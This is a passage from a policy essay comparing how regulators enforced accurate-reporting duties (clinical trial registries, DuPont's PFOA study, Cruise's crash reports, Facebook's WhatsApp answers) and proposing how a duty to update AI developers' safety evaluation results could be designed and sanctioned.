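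The sanctions also depend on a court that controls the proceedings. The judge sets the deadlines and decides what the jury hears, and the opponent's lawyers gain from finding mistakes. No judge oversees a public system card, and many of its readers have neither the money nor the access to check it. There is also no final judgment after which the duty can end, so a developer can go on benefiting from a wrong score until someone with authority intervenes.

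## How have safety regulators and other authorities enforced duties to report accurate results?

Outside the courts, a duty to report accurate results has little effect unless a regulator notices violations and acts on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine researchers for every day that clinical trial results are missing, but there is no public record of it ever doing so. The European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading statements, even though they hadn't affected its decision to approve Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp. The chemical company DuPont paid a record penalty 24 years after it first withheld data, while the robotaxi company Cruise lost its California driverless permit three weeks after filing an incomplete crash report.

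### Clinical trials: a duty with deadlines

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. Citeline's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026) gives the deadline as one year after the trial's primary completion date, when researchers finish collecting data on the main outcome. The FDA can impose penalties of up to $10,000 a day.

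The regulation also expressly requires a sponsor to fix an error in its posted results within 25 days of becoming aware of it. SB 53 has no express duty to correct.

Compliance with the one-year deadline has been poor. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 41% of them on time and 64% including late reports, and compliance had not improved since July 2018. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few. Some of the failures therefore probably came from a lack of staff and routine rather than a wish to hide bad news.

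Results missing from a registry may still be public. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had summary results in a registry, but 69% had a journal article. The law didn't require all of the trials to post results. An article is a weaker safeguard, though, because its authors choose which outcomes to emphasise, while registry entries are meant to cover a standard set that includes harms.

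Even without fines, the legal duty seems to have some effect. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that about nine in ten of the universities' trials past the one-year mark had no results on the registry in October 2020. American law covered only 4 of these 1,468 trials. In DeVito's sample, where the law applied to every trial, about 36% had no results. The comparison is rough, because British universities may have published results elsewhere and DeVito's sample included many companies, but the gap is large.

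### Notices without fines

The FDA normally warns a sponsor twice before fining it. The agency first sends a "pre-notice" that invites voluntary correction. If that fails, it can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to comply before it risks a penalty.

FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2026 and eight formal notices since 2021. Columbia Gorge News reported that none had led to a civil penalty. In July 2026, the table in FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* still listed eight notices and no penalties.

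Under this procedure, the daily rate rarely applies. A sponsor can expect to pay nothing if it is three years late but has received no notice, or if it receives both warnings and posts its results on the 29th day after the notice. The FDA's table shows response letters in six of the eight cases, dated between 108 and 304 days after the notice. A sponsor that took 108 days to comply would be 78 days past the deadline and could owe $780,000. But sponsors may have complied before the dates of the letters, so the true figure could be much lower.

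There is a reasonable case for the FDA's approach, since the agency wants the results more than the money, and a fine on a university hospital might come out of the hospital's research budget. Only about one pre-notice in 29 led to a formal notice. Most recipients may have complied after the pre-notice, or the FDA may not have pursued those who ignored it.

But pre-notices can only work on sponsors that receive them, and the FDA has sent about 18 a year, or fewer than 250 over 13 years. According to the FDA's reply to a petition from Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a student-led advocacy group, the petition asked the agency to send at least 250 a year and to actually fine sponsors that ignore a formal notice (FDA, 2024).

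In March 2026, the FDA sent a much larger batch of messages. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* reports that they concerned more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results or hadn't finished the registry's quality checks. At its usual rate, the FDA would need more than 160 years to send a pre-notice for each trial. The new messages weren't formal notices, and RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* reports that a spokesperson described them as outreach to promote voluntary compliance.

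The FDA also said that 29.6% of the trials it had analysed lacked results. That is lower than DeVito's 36%, but the two figures may not be comparable. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the agency didn't disclose which period it had examined. By either figure, a large minority of sponsors were still ignoring the duty years after it took effect.

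A regulator that delays using a power may also find it harder to use later. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission must go before a jury, not its own judges, to win civil penalties for securities fraud. MedPath's *FDA Increases Scrutiny on Clinical Trial Data Reporting* suggests that the decision may also limit the FDA's in-house penalty proceedings. No court has settled that question, and failing to post a trial result is very different from fraud.

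### The missing decade

The Department of Health and Human Services weakened the duty for some trials. Its regulation, which took effect in January 2017, excused sponsors from posting results for certain older trials of products that regulators approved only after the trial ended.

Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, and another plaintiff challenged the exemption in court. In *Seife v. HHS* (2020), Judge Naomi Buchwald held that the department had misread the law. Manso explains in *New York Judge Holds Additional Clinical Trial Results Must Be Reported* that sponsors therefore owed "basic results", such as whether a trial had succeeded, for the period from September 2007 to January 2017.

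The plaintiffs had also asked for an order compelling the government to issue notices of noncompliance, but they didn't get one. Wicks and Clissold (2020) wrote in the headline of *Court Determines that Decade's Worth of Missing Data Must Be Published* that enforcement "hinges on FDA discretion". *The Lost Decade* (2021) warned that the ruling would have less practical effect if the government didn't enforce it. Outsiders couldn't easily check, because the main public tracker of overdue trials still left out the 2007–2017 group in October 2020.

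The case shows that outsiders can win an argument about what the law requires and still be unable to make the regulator apply it. The Midas Project is in a similar position under SB 53, because only California's Attorney General can seek a penalty.

### DuPont's data on pregnant workers

DuPont used PFOA, a synthetic chemical that persists in the body for years, in connection with Teflon products at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981, the company studied pregnant workers and their babies and found the first direct evidence that PFOA crosses the human placenta, but it didn't send this evidence to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

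In EPA's view, section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act required the company to report. EPA (2013) explains in its memo on the settlement that a company must "immediately inform" the agency if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk. The duty continues until the company reports the information or knows that the agency has adequate information from another source.

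This is a duty to supplement that doesn't depend on any earlier statement. It would have applied to DuPont even if the company had never told EPA that PFOA was safe. An equivalent rule for AI would cover a developer that found a dangerous ability in a model it had never published results for.

EPA learned of the 1981 study in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents while suing the company over contaminated drinking water. EPA could have learned of it in May 1997, when it asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA under a hazardous waste permit, but DuPont's answer a month later left the study out. Regulators that question companies directly, as the Commission can now question AI developers, may therefore still get incomplete answers.

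EPA filed its first complaint in July 2004. By the end, it alleged eight violations, including failures to report polluted tap water, blood tests on residents and three studies on rats. But the 1981 study dominated the penalty. Until January 1997 the maximum was $25,000 a day, and after that it was $27,500:

$$5{,}709 \times \$25{,}000 + 1{,}495 \times \$27{,}500 = \$183{,}837{,}500$$

EPA doubted that it could win anything like that. DuPont had two good arguments for reducing it:

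| Assumption | Maximum for the 1981 study |
|---|---|
| Full daily rate from 1981 to 2001 | $183,837,500 |
| Full daily rate, but only for the five years before the complaint | $16,582,500 |
| One-thirtieth of the daily rate from 1981 to 2001 | $6,127,917 |

The five-year limit came from the general statute of limitations on civil penalties. The lower rate came from EPA's own policy, which reserved the full daily rate for failures that "directly disrupt" its ability to deal with a hazard. DuPont was ready to argue that the study only confirmed what EPA already knew from animal data. If DuPont had won on both the time limit and the rate, the maximum would have fallen to about $550,000. EPA had also never persuaded one of its judges to impose the full daily rate for a breach of section 8(e).

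The claim about tap water had a different weakness. In 1991, EPA had started a programme that let companies settle past failures to report, and over five years it issued so many notices, agreements and amendments that the rules became unclear. The judge wrote that she had "great difficulty making sense" of one of the documents, and EPA thought she might decide that it had waived the claim. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex also relied on an unclear text, but one that OpenAI itself had written.

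In December 2005, DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend another $6.25 million on two projects, including a $5 million study of whether its products break down into PFOA. The penalty was the largest civil administrative penalty EPA had ever obtained under any federal environmental law (EPA, 2005). DuPont settled without admitting liability (Los Angeles Times, *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*), and a spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting requirements differently (*DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades*, 2005).

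The $10.25 million penalty was a little over three hours' revenue for DuPont, which had annual sales of roughly $27 billion. Using its usual methods for violations of reporting duties, EPA concluded that DuPont had gained much less than that by breaking the rules. A method that counted the profits DuPont might have lost if EPA had acted on the evidence in 1981 could give a very different answer.

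The case did change some behaviour. After the first complaint, companies sent EPA significantly more reports under section 8(e) and also volunteered useful information. EPA welcomed the extra material, unlike the overloaded patent examiners. It also used information from the settlement in later orders about drinking water. Private lawsuits cost DuPont much more than the EPA case did. In 2017, DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours agreed to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,500 claims over PFOA.

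### Cruise's missing 20 feet

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had a standing order that required companies to report such crashes. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise had to file a report within one day of learning of the crash and an updated one on the tenth day. After that, for any month in which it received material new information, it had to file another update by the 15th of the next month. Each report had to describe what happened before, during and after the crash.

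| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 October 2023 | Cruise gives NHTSA a full video, but its first report omits the dragging |
| 11 October | Its ten-day report omits the dragging too |
| 19 October | California's utilities commission receives the full video |
| 24 October | California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspends Cruise's driverless permit |
| 3 November | Cruise files a report that describes the dragging |
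| June 2024 | The utilities commission imposes a penalty of $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA imposes a penalty of $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Cruise agrees to a criminal fine of $500,000 |

On the morning after the crash, Cruise employees tried to show NHTSA the video during a call, but technical difficulties stopped the part with the dragging from playing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The employees didn't mention the dragging on the call. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video the same day, and the agency said it discovered the omission by watching it, in a statement quoted in SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024).

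Cruise could have argued that the agency already had the information, which is a valid excuse under section 8(e) and in federal lawsuits. Neither NHTSA nor the prosecutors accepted that sending the video made up for the incomplete reports. That seems right, because a regulator relies on the written account to decide which evidence to examine first. An AI developer that left a failed test out of its summary shouldn't be able to defend itself by showing that the test appears deep in the raw logs.

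The three authorities each punished something slightly different. NHTSA alleged that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both reports but left it out. In addition to the penalty, NHTSA's order imposed at least two years of closer supervision. Cruise had to report every 90 days on material software updates, known traffic violations and the benchmarks it used to judge whether its cars were safe. Cruise also checked all its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. Those four crashes happened at low speed and caused no severe injuries, but NHTSA might never have learned of the missing details without that check.

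The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services, objected to a 3 October phone call in which a Cruise employee described only the first stop to one of its analysts. The commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) explains that a company can break the rule against misleading the commission by leaving out an essential fact, even without intending to deceive. The ruling also criticised a Cruise blog post that claimed the company had "proactively shared information" with regulators.

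Cruise first offered to pay $75,000 (IoT World Today, *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*, 2024). The final penalty was $112,500, or $7,500 for each of 15 days, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum. The 2023 ruling had also listed a law that allows up to $100,000 per offence, so the maximum depended on which provision applied. The commission rejected calls for an independent investigation (SFist, *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident*, 2024).

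Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. Cruise admitted the charge under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it meets certain conditions during that time. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself, publishing the findings and parting with the employees it held responsible.

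The three penalties came to about $2.1 million. General Motors, which owned Cruise, reported losing about $2.7 billion on the business in 2023, so the penalties were less than 0.1% of that loss. Cruise's $8 million settlement with the injured woman cost nearly four times as much as the penalties.

Losing its permit hurt Cruise far more than the penalty did. *Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty after failing to fully report crash* (Chapman, 2024) reports that Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars. According to CBT News, the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 900 of its 3,800 employees. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost and the competition. The effect of the misleading reports can't be separated from that of the crash, because the Department of Motor Vehicles acted over both. But Cruise might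 have kept more of its regulators' trust if it had described the whole crash on the first day.

### Facebook's answers about WhatsApp

In 2014, Facebook asked the European Commission to approve its purchase of WhatsApp. One concern was that Facebook might combine the two companies' data on the same people. Facebook told the Commission in its formal notification, and again in reply to a written question, that it couldn't reliably match the accounts automatically. The Commission approved the deal on 3 October 2014.

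The European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) cites WhatsApp's announcement in August 2016 that it might link phone numbers to Facebook accounts. The *Final Report of the Hearing Officer* shows that the inquiry began before this announcement. On 30 June 2016, Facebook itself sent the Commission a paper about planned products that relied on a form of matching "not widely available in 2014". Four weeks later, the Commission formally demanded more information.

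The Commission found that the matching was technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew this. In March 2017, Facebook admitted that its answers had been incorrect or misleading and that it had been negligent. The Commission announced the fine on 18 May, less than 11 months after the paper that prompted its questions.

The Commission didn't have to prove that the answers had changed its decision. It was sure they hadn't, because in 2014 it had also assessed the deal on the assumption that matching was possible. This standard is nearly the opposite of the *Therasense* test for patents, and it suits safety results better. A regulator that has to prove what it would have decided with accurate information may lose even when the company's answer was plainly false. A company also shouldn't benefit because the regulator was careful enough to consider the worst case.

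The Commission could have fined Facebook up to 1% of its turnover. It fined the company €110 million ($122 million), about 0.4% of its 2016 revenue of about $27.6 billion, and had reduced the amount because Facebook cooperated. Such fines were much smaller under the older merger rules. The drug company Sanofi paid €50,000 in 1999, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *European Commission Fines Facebook €110 Million for Providing Misleading Information* (2017).

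Facebook also kept WhatsApp. The fine was about 0.6% of the takeover price, which Yeni Şafak's *EU fines Facebook €110m for misleading WhatsApp info* gives as €17 billion. The Commission can revoke an approval that rests on incorrect information, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU Commission fines Facebook €110m for providing misleading information* (2017), but it concluded that this approval did not rest on any. BEUC (2017), the European consumer organisation, welcomed the fine but regretted that the Commission hadn't reopened the case. The Commission's findings would have made revoking the approval hard to justify. But a company deciding whether to check its answers more carefully might still think a fine of 0.6% of the takeover price was worth paying for a quick approval.

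The Commission later used the same power to fine General Electric €52 million in 2019 and Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million in 2021 for giving incorrect or misleading information in merger cases. Companies notifying a merger therefore know that the Commission does impose these fines, whereas sponsors of clinical trials with overdue results have little reason to expect one.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Main breach | Time until the authority had the information | Penalty relative to the company |
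|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Failure to disclose results | Visible once the deadline passes | None |
| DuPont, 1981 study | Failure to disclose | Nearly 20 years | About 0.04% of annual sales |
| Cruise | Incomplete reports, then failure to correct them | Same day for NHTSA, 16 days for the utilities commission | Less than 0.1% of its 2023 loss |
| Facebook | Statements wrong when made | About 21 months | About 0.4% of annual revenue |

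The percentages use different bases, so they only give a sense of scale, but they don't rise with the seriousness of the breach. DuPont withheld evidence about unborn children for two decades and paid a much smaller share of its revenue than Facebook did for two statements that made no difference to the outcome. Much of this gap comes from the law, because EPA had to multiply a daily amount by a disputed number of days, while the Commission could start from a percentage of turnover.

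The speed of detection depended mostly on where the evidence was. Anyone can spot a missing trial result, because the registry shows when the trial ended. NHTSA had the Cruise video within a day. But DuPont's study stayed in its own files until an opponent in a lawsuit obtained it, and the Commission learned about Facebook's matching only when Facebook wanted to use it. Evidence that an AI safety result is faulty is usually held inside the company, as DuPont's study was.

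None of these authorities punished a company mainly for failing to update a statement that had once been true. The Commission's case against Facebook was that its 2014 answers were false when it gave them, so Facebook would probably have had a complete defence if the matching had become possible only in 2015. NHTSA did impose a written duty to update, but Cruise knew about the dragging before it filed anything. There is therefore good precedent for punishing a developer that hides or misstates a result, but much less for punishing one that fails to update a result that was accurate when disclosed.

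Fines also mattered less to Cruise than losing its permit to run driverless cars. Because Cruise needed that permit, California could stop its cars within weeks, while the first fine took more than eight months. SB 53 doesn't require AI developers to have a permit to release a model, so California has no comparable power over a developer that files a misleading safety report.

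## What would an enforceable duty for AI developers look like, and would it discourage testing?

A duty to report bad results could discourage testing, because a developer that has to disclose only what it knows can avoid the duty by not testing. The law can prevent this by requiring retesting as well as disclosure, but only if developers also have good reason to think someone will notice if they hide a result. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to this. The American state laws don't expressly require a developer to retest an unchanged model.

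### Why disclosure rules can reduce testing

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled companies that don't know how much harm their products will cause but can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, companies publish good results and withhold bad ones. Buyers distrust silence, but they can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad result or never ran the test, and that uncertainty protects companies with dangerous products.

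If disclosure is mandatory, a company can no longer hide bad results, so testing is riskier. Not testing also becomes safer, because buyers stop suspecting silent companies of hiding anything. As a result, fewer companies test.

Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers the unfavorable results that companies already have, while voluntary disclosure leads companies to run more tests, some of which produce favorable results that buyers would otherwise have missed. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple way to predict which effect would be larger.

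In their model, the advantage of voluntary disclosure comes entirely from that extra good news. Bad news matters more when a test is for dangerous abilities, especially to people who never bought the product, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals attack with an AI system's help. This favours mandatory disclosure. But the model assumes that a company can't make its product safer after learning of a risk. AI developers can add safeguards, even without telling anyone why, so deterring tests could do more harm than the model suggests.

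In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) found that sellers who are allowed to withhold information gather more of it than is socially worthwhile, and that requiring them to disclose it is desirable. By that reasoning, a disclosure duty that discouraged a few tests might do no harm. But AI developers seem unlikely to test too much for catastrophic risks, because outsiders would bear most of the harm.

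*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that a duty to disclose safety tests may deter some AI developers from testing rigorously. Nobody knows how common this would be, but organisations do sometimes avoid uncomfortable facts. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

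Polinsky and Shavell also point to a remedy. If a government could perfectly control how much companies test, mandatory disclosure would be better, because no company could avoid disclosing risks by not testing for them. But real testing rules leave gaps. They note that American bicycle makers had to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for anyone heavier.

### A simple model of the developer's choice

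A simpler model than theirs shows how different rules might work together. Let *V* be what a developer gains from knowing a test result, after paying for the test. Let *p* be the chance of a bad result and *C* the cost of disclosing it, including lost sales, extra safeguards and legal claims. A developer that would disclose a bad result tests only if

$$V > pC$$

Now let *q* be the chance that someone discovers a hidden result, and *S* everything the developer would then lose. It hides a bad result if

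$$qS < C$$

A developer that plans to hide bad results expects testing to cost it only *pqS*, so it may run tests that an honest developer would avoid.

Suppose *V* is $5 million, *p* is 20%, *C* is $40 million, *q* is 10% and *S* is $100 million. Disclosing a bad result costs $40 million, while hiding it costs an average of $10 million (10% of $100 million), so the developer would hide it. The expected cost of testing is therefore 20% of $10 million, or $2 million, which is less than the $5 million benefit. So the developer tests and hides any bad result, much as DuPont did with its study of pregnant workers.

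If better detection raises *q* to 50%, hiding a bad result has an expected cost of $50 million, so disclosure becomes cheaper. But testing now has an expected cost of 20% of $40 million, or $8 million, so the developer doesn't test, and neither the public nor the developer learns of the danger.

A safe harbour, which protects a developer from some legal consequences if it discloses promptly, lowers *C*. If it removes $25 million of legal costs, $15 million remains. When *q* is still 10%, the developer hides the result anyway, because hiding costs $10 million on average and disclosing costs $15 million. With better detection, it discloses. Testing then costs only $3 million on average, so the developer also tests.

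Scheduled retesting makes the developer run the test but doesn't by itself stop it from hiding the result.

| Rule | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of hiding | Does it test? | What happens to a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $40 million | $10 million | Yes | Hidden |
| Better detection | $40 million | $50 million | No | Never found |
| Safe harbour | $15 million | $10 million | Yes | Hidden |
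| Scheduled retesting | $40 million | $10 million | Yes | Hidden |
| Better detection and safe harbour | $15 million | $50 million | Yes | Disclosed |
| Better detection and scheduled retesting | $40 million | $50 million | Yes | Disclosed |

With these invented figures, no option works without better detection, but better detection alone makes the outcome worse. The last row also includes a penalty for skipping the test, which must exceed the $3 million the developer saves by skipping it (the $8 million expected cost minus the $5 million benefit). A missed test is easy to spot, like a missing result on a clinical trial registry.

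A regulator could also discourage developers from skipping a retest by treating the model as having crossed the danger threshold. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a similar adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason. A developer that skipped the retest would face roughly the $40 million cost for certain, instead of a 20% chance of it, so it would do better to test. This rule removes the protection that silence gives companies in Polinsky and Shavell's model.

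The risk of discouraging tests is probably small for a new flagship model. Its developer needs the results to design safeguards and reassure customers, so *V* is high. *V* is much lower for an older model that the developer is about to replace, even if thousands of customers still use it. Scheduled retests are therefore most useful for older models. But the Code waives its six-monthly update when a more capable model is less than a month away.

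### What reformers have proposed

Brundage and colleagues have the most developed proposal for keeping results current. Auditors would downgrade a certification when its conditions no longer hold. They would also review slow-moving matters such as company governance once or twice a year, examine new releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the fastest-changing parts of a product automatically. The group concedes there is no consensus on how large a change in ability should trigger recertification.

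Kolt and colleagues want developers to report tests they run both before and after release. They leave open whether a date or a level of risk should determine when a developer reports. Bowen and colleagues would have developers disclose, at a minimum, whether a model exceeds preset thresholds for dangerous abilities, though they don't propose a rule on updates. This minimum would be a good starting point for a duty to update, since everyone would be watching the same thresholds.

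| Proposal | Updates | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Includes tests after release, but sets no timing | Government, helped by approved auditors | Legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting |
| Bowen and colleagues | None specified | Government institutes with access to models without safeguards | None specified |
| Brundage and colleagues | Findings lapse when their conditions change | Independent auditors | Downgraded certification |
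| Kierans and colleagues | Continuing engagement with new risks | Courts and a federal certification body | Liability for negligence |

Kolt and colleagues also describe a version that could work without legislation, in which developers would pay a bond when they joined a reporting scheme and get it back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. A bond is easier to enforce than a fine because the scheme already holds the money, but the companies most likely to hide results have little reason to join.

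Developers that never run a test could still be liable for negligence. Kierans and colleagues recount a 1932 American case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not providing a working radio receiver, although most tugs lacked one. A radio cost little compared with the cargo at risk. By the same reasoning, a court could blame a developer for failing to rerun a cheap hacking test, even if no competitor reran its own. A victim would have to show what a careful developer would have done, but would not have to prove what this developer knew.

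Liability can support a disclosure duty but can't replace it, because no developer could pay for every loss in a large enough catastrophe, and compensation can't undo deaths. Polinsky and Shavell do find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same result under strict liability, where a company pays for harm however careful it was. Buyers then don't need to know about the risk because the company will compensate them. If buyers can also take precautions, companies may even want to publish bad news, since careful customers make fewer claims.

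Kierans and colleagues also suggest rewarding developers that adopt rigorous safety practices. They cite the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the American nuclear industry's liability for accidents. A similar limit for certified AI developers might encourage more of them to seek certification, but as the group acknowledges, the nuclear limit doesn't reduce the harm an accident can do. Victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the limit.

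### Designing the duty

A workable rule could borrow from these proposals and from the laws discussed earlier. The table compares versions that a developer could easily avoid with stronger ones.

| Part | Easy to avoid | Harder to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer learns of a problem | The same, plus a retest every six months while the model is on sale |
| Materiality | The developer judges each case | A crossed threshold, or a change larger than a margin published in advance |
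| Deadline | "A reasonable amount of time" | Seven days to mark a result as under review, 30 days to correct it |
| Recipient | The regulator | The regulator gets the full record, and the public gets the new score and the reason for the change |
| Old versions | The developer can overwrite them | The old result stays online with a dated note |
| Responsible person | The company | A named executive who signs each correction |

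Six months matches the Code's interval for updated reports, so companies that have signed the Code could use the same timetable. But the rule should drop the Code's exception for unchanged models, because new prompts can reveal an ability the model already had. A regulator could shorten the interval for models close to a threshold.

The rule also has to specify how hard the developer must try to elicit a model's capabilities, because a company could rerun last year's test with the same prompts and truthfully report that nothing has changed. The Code requires full evaluations to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what potential attackers could do, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) sets out. That standard can rise as the field advances, unlike a fixed test such as the one for bicycle brakes. Brundage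 and colleagues would also let outside auditors choose the methods, which would make it harder for a developer to pick an easy test.

The deadline should run from the day the developer's evaluation team records the new result. If it ran from the day management approved a correction, management could delay the deadline by prolonging the debate over the correction. Seven days is enough to add the words "under review" to a system card, and 30 should usually be enough to rerun a test. A developer that needs longer could explain why and give a new date.

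A safe harbour should protect a developer that meets both deadlines from penalties for an honest error. It shouldn't protect the developer from victims' claims, because that would give it less reason to make its models safe. California's SB 53 already has a similar exception for false statements made reasonably and in good faith. The legislature could add that the exception ends if the developer fails to correct the statement within 30 days of learning that it is wrong. This condition would resolve the argument over whether leaving a false result online counts as "making" a statement.

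The named executive shouldn't be the person trying to sell the model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* treats a developer as having allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run research or product development. That executive could certify twice a year that they had asked every evaluation team for new results and reported the material ones. Having to ask would make it harder for them to excuse an omission by saying they didn't know about a result. Some evidence suggests that signatures help, since Brundage and colleagues cite research in which financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings.

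### Which sanctions would work?

The mildest sanction is a public notice that a result is overdue or unreliable. A notice costs little to publish and can warn customers within days, but it puts no pressure on a developer whose customers don't read such notices.

The next step would be to bar the developer from using the old score in advertising, in a bid for a government contract or as evidence that it complies with the law. This resembles how courts exclude evidence that a party disclosed late, and it would take away part of what the developer gained from the delay. The public could still see the score, marked as unreliable.

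A regulator could also make the developer hand over the money it earned by delaying. Suppose a developer makes $10 million a month by leaving a false score uncorrected for six months. Handing over the $60 million would only put it back where it started. But if regulators catch only one such case in four, the penalty has to be four times the gain, or $240 million, before delaying is no longer profitable on average.

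The size of a fine matters for the same reason. The table compares SB 53's cap with the EU's 3% of worldwide turnover.

| Developer's annual revenue | SB 53 maximum for one violation | Share of revenue | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | 0.1% | $30 million |
| $5 billion | $1 million | 0.02% | $150 million |
| $20 billion | $1 million | 0.005% | $600 million |

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes and $600 million in about 11 days. An earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum penalty at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but even that is 0.05% of this developer's annual revenue.

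In the model above, disclosing a bad result costs $40 million. If a fine were the only consequence of hiding it, a $1 million fine wouldn't change the developer's decision even if discovery were certain. With a $600 million fine, hiding the result would cost more on average than disclosing it once the chance of discovery passed 6.7%, which is $40 million divided by $600 million. But regulators rarely impose the maximum. Facebook's fine over WhatsApp was about 0.4% of its revenue. The same share here would be $80 million, which would deter hiding the result only if the chance of discovery exceeded 50%.

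Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) lists the violations that can be fined under SB 53. Never retesting an old model is not one of them, unless the developer's framework promised a retest.

Suspending sales is the most severe sanction. Cruise's experience suggests that companies fear it more than fines, and the Commission can already ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But a suspension hurts customers, including those who use the model to defend their computers. If regulators suspended every model with a bad score, they would raise *C* and give developers another reason not to test. It makes more sense to reserve suspension for developers that hide results or repeatedly miss retests. A regulator could also block the developer's next release until it had corrected the old result, which would pressure the company without cutting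 off existing customers.

### One result under three rules

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 March and reports that it solved 30% of a set of hacking tasks. The developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards once a model solves 50%. On 1 May, the developer's engineers test the same model with better prompts and tools, and it solves 55%.

If the developer has signed the EU's Code, it probably has to update its Model Report. A new score that crosses the developer's own threshold should undermine its reasons for accepting the risk, unless it had already applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. The AI Office may not see the new score until July if the full risk assessment takes two months, and the public may never see it.

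This depends on the engineers having tried the better prompts. According to the European Commission's text, the lighter evaluations that companies run between full assessments don't have to follow the appendix that requires state-of-the-art elicitation. A developer could keep using its old prompts, keep getting 30%, and skip the six-monthly update because the model's abilities apparently hadn't changed. If the better methods were already standard in March, the developer should have used them before release, so its first assessment was inadequate.

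Under SB 53, the developer doesn't have to publish a new transparency report, because it hasn't modified the model. Nor is the new score one of the critical safety incidents described in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). But the developer must follow its framework, so it may have to add the stronger safeguards. California could therefore require the developer to act on the new score without requiring it to tell the public. If the developer repeated in June that the model was below the threshold, however, it would be making a new false statement.

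The third rule applies the wording of Federal Rule 26(e) to published safety results. The 55% score makes the old 30% result materially incomplete, so the developer must supplement it whether or not it was wrong in March. Under the deadlines suggested above, the developer would mark the old score as under review by 8 May and publish the new one by 31 May.

| | EU Code | SB 53 | Rule modelled on 26(e) |
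|---|---|---|---|
| Must the regulator hear? | Probably | Only if the result affects a summary of internal-use risk, or the framework promises it | Yes, if the rule names the regulator as a recipient |
| Must the public hear? | Only if necessary to assess or reduce the risk | No clear duty | Yes |
| Deadline | A reasonable time, then five business days | None for the public result | "Timely", or a fixed number of days |
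| What if nobody had tried better prompts? | The old score might survive the lighter tests | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |

The last row shows the weakness of borrowing from litigation. AI developers have no opposing party looking for their mistakes, so a duty based on Rule 26(e) would still need scheduled retests.

### Trivial updates, noisy scores and dangerous details

Developers could reasonably object that they change their products constantly and would have to issue corrections every day. Too many notices would also hide the important ones, as happened when patent applicants overwhelmed examiners with documents. The duty should therefore require formal notices only for results that the developer used to justify releasing the model, with everything else recorded in a dated change log. For example, a small correction to a score for health advice would go in the log, while a hacking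 score that crossed a threshold would need a notice.

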